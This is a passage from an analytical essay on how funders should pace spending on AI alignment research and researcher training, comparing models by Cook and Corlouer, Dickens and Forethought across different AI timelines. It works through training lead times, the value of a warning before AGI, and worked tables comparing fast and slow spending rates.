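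The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent only about five minutes thinking about some of them. He later let nearly all of them vary at random instead of fixing each at a best guess. The best constant spending rate was then only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few random samples, so these figures are rough too, but they suggest that the highest rates in the table suit only a funder who is fairly sure that AGI is near.

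The smooth growth rate also leaves out a serious risk of saving. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after Cook and Corlouer published.

### Why Dickens's rates are lower

Michael Dickens built a simpler model a year earlier, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021). He assumed that making AGI safe takes some unknown amount of research. In the model, everyone survives if funders have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. Funders choose a spending rate once a decade.

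If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, about three decades away, the best spending rate peaks at around 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the best rate is zero for 50 years and then about 1%. Even if the median is ten years away, the best rate is only 5% in the first decade, and 1–2% after that if AGI still hasn't arrived. Cook and Corlouer's rates for a median of eight years are five to seven times as high.

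Most of the difference probably comes from how the models value leftover money. In Dickens's model, funders who survive can spend it on other good things, and they gain in proportion to the logarithm of what they have left. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success, so any money unspent when AGI arrives is wasted. When Dickens left out the value of leftover money in an earlier draft, the best spending rates were much higher, and under some conditions funders spent everything at a certain point.

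Growth in funders' money probably explains some of the rest. If a funder's money grows by 20% a year, it can spend nearly that share each year without its capital shrinking. Cook and Corlouer found lower optimal spending rates when they assumed slower growth, but these were still higher than the rates at which funders were spending.

Which model fits better depends on the funder. A foundation that also pays for malaria nets has good uses for money it doesn't spend on AI, and might still have them after AGI, so Dickens's lower rates make some sense for it. A foundation that funds only alignment research gets little from money left over. Dickens himself says AGI might change the economy so much that charitable money becomes nearly useless.

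### Where the time to train people comes in

Dickens assumes that funders can turn any amount of money into research instantly, but acknowledges that they can't. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money spent on a student adds to the stock of research in the same year, even though the student may not become senior for another six years.

Adding the delay makes training less valuable, but not always more urgent. Suppose a funder knows that AGI will arrive in exactly eight years. Waiting a year to hire someone with a six-month lead time cuts their useful years from 7.5 to 6.5, a loss of 13%. Waiting a year to start a six-year apprenticeship cuts its useful years from 2 to 1, a loss of half. A funder who is sure of the date should therefore pay for the slowest training first.

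If the chance of arrival is the same every year, waiting reduces the value of both investments by the same percentage, because the expected time until arrival stays the same. The funder then only needs to compare the yearly chance of arrival with the growth of its money. At 8.5% growth, waiting a year is better than spending now if the median arrival date is more than about 8.5 years away, assuming that training costs the same later. Most people's forecasts fall between these two cases.

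Mentors' time, unlike money, can't be saved for later. If a senior researcher has room for a trainee in 2027 and nobody pays for one, the field can't use that place in 2030. The researcher may do more research in 2027 instead, but the field will have one fewer potential mentor later. So a funder whose median forecast for transformative AI is late might reasonably save most of its money and still pay for every good training place it can find.

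A reader asked Dickens how his model would apply to people rather than money. He replied that the only way to save labour is to use some of it to bring in more. He then tried a case in which the field had 1% of the labour it needed, recruiting and training increased that labour by 20% a year, and the median date was 2050. In the best plan, everyone worked on growing the field until 2050 instead of doing research. The result changed little when he accounted for researchers staying in the field from year to year.

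Growing from 1% to 100% at 20% a year takes about 25 years, so earlier research would have had little chance of being enough. But the plan gives up on the half of cases in which AGI arrives before 2050. It also requires people who have never done research to train others to do it. It therefore seems wrong as advice on training researchers, though it shows how strongly compounding can favour field-building.

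Cook and Corlouer's second model fits this problem better, because it covers things that grow, such as people, skills and trust. The funder can use up some of this stock on urgent work that soon loses its value. If the median forecast for transformative AI is 2030, the best plan uses up 5–10% of the stock each year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it uses up at most about 3%. These rates are far below those for money. Together, the two models suggest spending money quickly while letting trained people spend much of their time building skills and training others.

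But that conclusion depends on fast growth. Cook and Corlouer assume that the stock grows by 40% a year, slowing to 20%. In the earlier mentoring example, the number of senior researchers grows by only about 13% a year in the long run, once the new senior researchers also mentor. Slower growth weakens the case for holding people back from urgent research.

### Waiting for a warning

A funder might prefer to save until AGI is clearly close and then spend heavily. Cook and Corlouer allow for this with a "fire alarm", a warning from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. They guess that the warning would come about half a year before AGI, based on how far a less cautious company might be behind the leader, but it could come anywhere from a month to two years before.

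In one version, the funder spends 10% of its money in the six months after the warning, and the score is 36% higher than with no warning. That would raise a 30% chance of success to about 41%. In another, it spends 20% over a year, and the score is 56% higher. Since the second version allows both more time and more spending, the two figures don't show how much of the extra gain comes from each.

The results that include a warning shouldn't be taken literally. The exponent for research spending falls from 0.3 to 0.05 after the warning, so the comparison between spending before and after it depends on the unit of money. Leaving aside the effect of existing research, if money is measured in millions of dollars, as in the model, $400 million a year buys about a fifth as much research after the warning as before it. If money is measured in billions, it buys about a quarter more. The main results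 don't have this problem because they don't include a warning.

The exponent is low because Cook and Corlouer reasonably expected that only a few highly skilled researchers, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the information and tools to do useful work after the warning. In their model, doubling the money spent on research then adds only 3.5% to the research done, while having done twice as much research beforehand adds 23%. This may be why the best plan is to spend faster before a warning than if there were none, a result that surprised them.

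Most training would take too long to help. Someone who applied to MATS on the day of a six-month warning would wait about four months to start. The experienced recruit in the earlier example would produce nothing in those six months. With a year's warning, the recruit would contribute a quarter of a senior-year, and a doctoral student would have only just chosen a topic.

This reduces the value of waiting. Suppose a funder has $100 million and there are 20 senior researchers, each able to make good use of $2 million a year for engineers, AI agents and computing. They could use all of it over the next three years. If the funder instead invests the money at 8.5% and a warning comes after three years, it will have $128 million, but the 20 researchers can use only $20 million of that in the next six months.

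To justify waiting, each dollar spent after the warning would then have to do 5 times as much good as one spent before it, or 10 times if there is only a 50% chance of a warning. With a year's notice, those figures fall to 2.5 and 5. If the funder could train new researchers immediately, it could use the whole $128 million, and each dollar spent after the warning would have to do only 1.6 times as much good, even with a 50% chance of a warning.

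Spending earlier on training would make the saved money more useful. If $20 million had produced another 20 senior researchers in time, the funder could use $40 million with six months' warning, or $80 million with a year's warning. A reserve therefore makes most sense for a funder that has already paid to train the people who would use it.

Real warnings are also less clear than the one in the model. For example, some forecasters moved their dates much earlier after METR's report on Anthropic, but Naam disagreed. A funder who waits until everyone agrees will have less warning than one who acts on disputed evidence.

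AI agents could change when funders should spend. Forethought points out that once AI can do a particular job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as it likes without recruiting anyone. Saved money could then buy a lot of research very quickly. For now, though, the funder would also need people who can judge the agents' ideas.

### Forethought's estimates for funders

Forethought compares three dates for AI that fully automates AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It published the comparison on 22 January 2026 as a "rough research note" and said it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

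Its figure of 30–50% for the extra value of avoiding a takeover in the 2035 case comes from guesses by the researchers Mia Taylor and William MacAskill and doesn't depend on training. Assuming no AI takeover, each guessed four probabilities for each date: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that people with good enough values have some control, and that they then use it well. Multiplying the four gives the value of the future on a scale from 0 to 1.

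| Arrival | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2035 value is 29% higher than the 2027 value for Taylor and 54% higher for MacAskill. The early case does worse mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and the late case does worse mainly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence. Taylor's figures are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, so the two agree much more on the ranking of the dates than on how good the future will be.

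The calculation assumes that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that the chance of reaching such a future after clearing all four hurdles doesn't depend on the date. Someone who thinks a merely decent future is worth a lot would need to redo the calculation.

Forethought's advice that funders focus on dates closer to 2035 depends more on its doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027. It doesn't estimate how much could be spent. If, for illustration, a funder could usefully spend only 40% of its money before an early arrival of transformative AI but all of it before 2035, and each dollar reduced takeover risk equally, its leverage would be about 3.3 to 3.8 times as high in the 2035 case as in the early one. A researcher who is ready to start now doesn't face this spending limit.

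Resources also grow over time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which has paid for much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make its resources 2 to 6 times as large, though the problem would probably be less neglected by then.

Events since January support both sides. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, which shows that a funder can commit large sums quickly. But that is far from tens of billions, and Coefficient Giving says it lacks people for promising projects. Some forecasts have also moved transformative AI much closer. A funder who now thinks the 2027 case is four times as likely as the 2035 case should give the 2027 case more weight, even if its leverage there is only a third as high.

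The date that matters for spending may also come before the technical milestone. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) argues that people should ask what they can do to shape the outcome, rather than what AI will be able to do. If companies and governments make their most important decisions a year before AI automates research, a funder has a year less than a forecast of that automation suggests.

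### Paying for early and late arrival at once

A funder doesn't have to choose one date, and with diminishing returns it usually shouldn't. Suppose it divides its budget between quick projects for early arrival and training for late arrival, and both have Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3. If *w* is how much more the early work matters at equal spending, the best ratio of early to late spending is

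w^(1/(1 − 0.3)) = w^1.43

When early work matters twice as much, the best split is 73% for the early case and 27% for training, which does 25% more good than spending everything on the early case. When it matters four times as much, 12% should still go to training. This is a more specific argument for splitting the money than Ord's general case for a broad portfolio, but it holds only if the funder can spend both amounts well, since too much money for quick projects could mostly raise salaries.

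*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much funders lose by planning for the wrong date. It compares a forecast with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast could raise their score by roughly 20–40% by switching to the plan for the right one. Cook's summary says that wrongly expecting a late date is the worse mistake, but his analysis says the opposite, so it's hard to know which to worry about more.

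He also finds that moving from a 40% to a 60% chance of the early forecast hardly changes the best plan. A funder torn between the two forecasts can therefore choose a compromise and stop worrying about small changes in them.

This advice is for whoever controls most of the money. A small donor should look at what large funders are leaving out. If large funders are mostly paying experienced teams to work faster, the donor might do more good by spending all its money on junior jobs and mentoring, even if its own median forecast for transformative AI is early. If they are paying for hundreds of doctorates, the donor could do more good by funding experienced teams, even if its forecast is late.

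A funder keeping a reserve for training people in the 2030s should probably hold less of it in shares of today's leading AI companies. Forethought expects those shares to do best if AGI comes early and thinks a later date brings more risk of a crash. The funder would then have the most money if AGI came early, when it had the least time to spend it, and the least money if AGI came later, when there was time to train people.

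### What fast and slow spending deliver after 3 and 15 years

Suppose three funds each start with $100 million. Every year, the first spends 30% of what it has at the start of the year, the second 10% and the third 5%, and the rest grows by 8.5%. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Rate | Spent by year 3 | Left in year 3 | Spent by year 15 | Of this, spent more than 6 years earlier | Left in year 15 |
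|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 44 | 123 | 114 | 2 |
| 10% | 29 | 93 | 128 | 82 | 70 |
| 5% | 15 | 110 | 94 | 51 | 158 |

If transformative AI came after three years, the 30% fund would have paid for over four times as much work as the 5% fund. None of the people on six-year routes would have finished, so the extra work would consist of quick projects, hiring and whatever trainees had produced. With six months' warning, the 20 researchers in the earlier example could use another $20 million from either fund, which would leave $90 million in the 5% fund with no use.

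After 15 years, the 10% fund would have spent slightly more than the 30% fund and still have $70 million. But the 30% fund would have spent $114 million early enough for six-year training to finish, compared with $82 million for the 10% fund. The 5% fund would have spent the least, and only about half of that in time. The $158 million it had left could be valuable if AI agents were doing good research by then and enough people could direct them, but someone would have had to pay to train those people years before.
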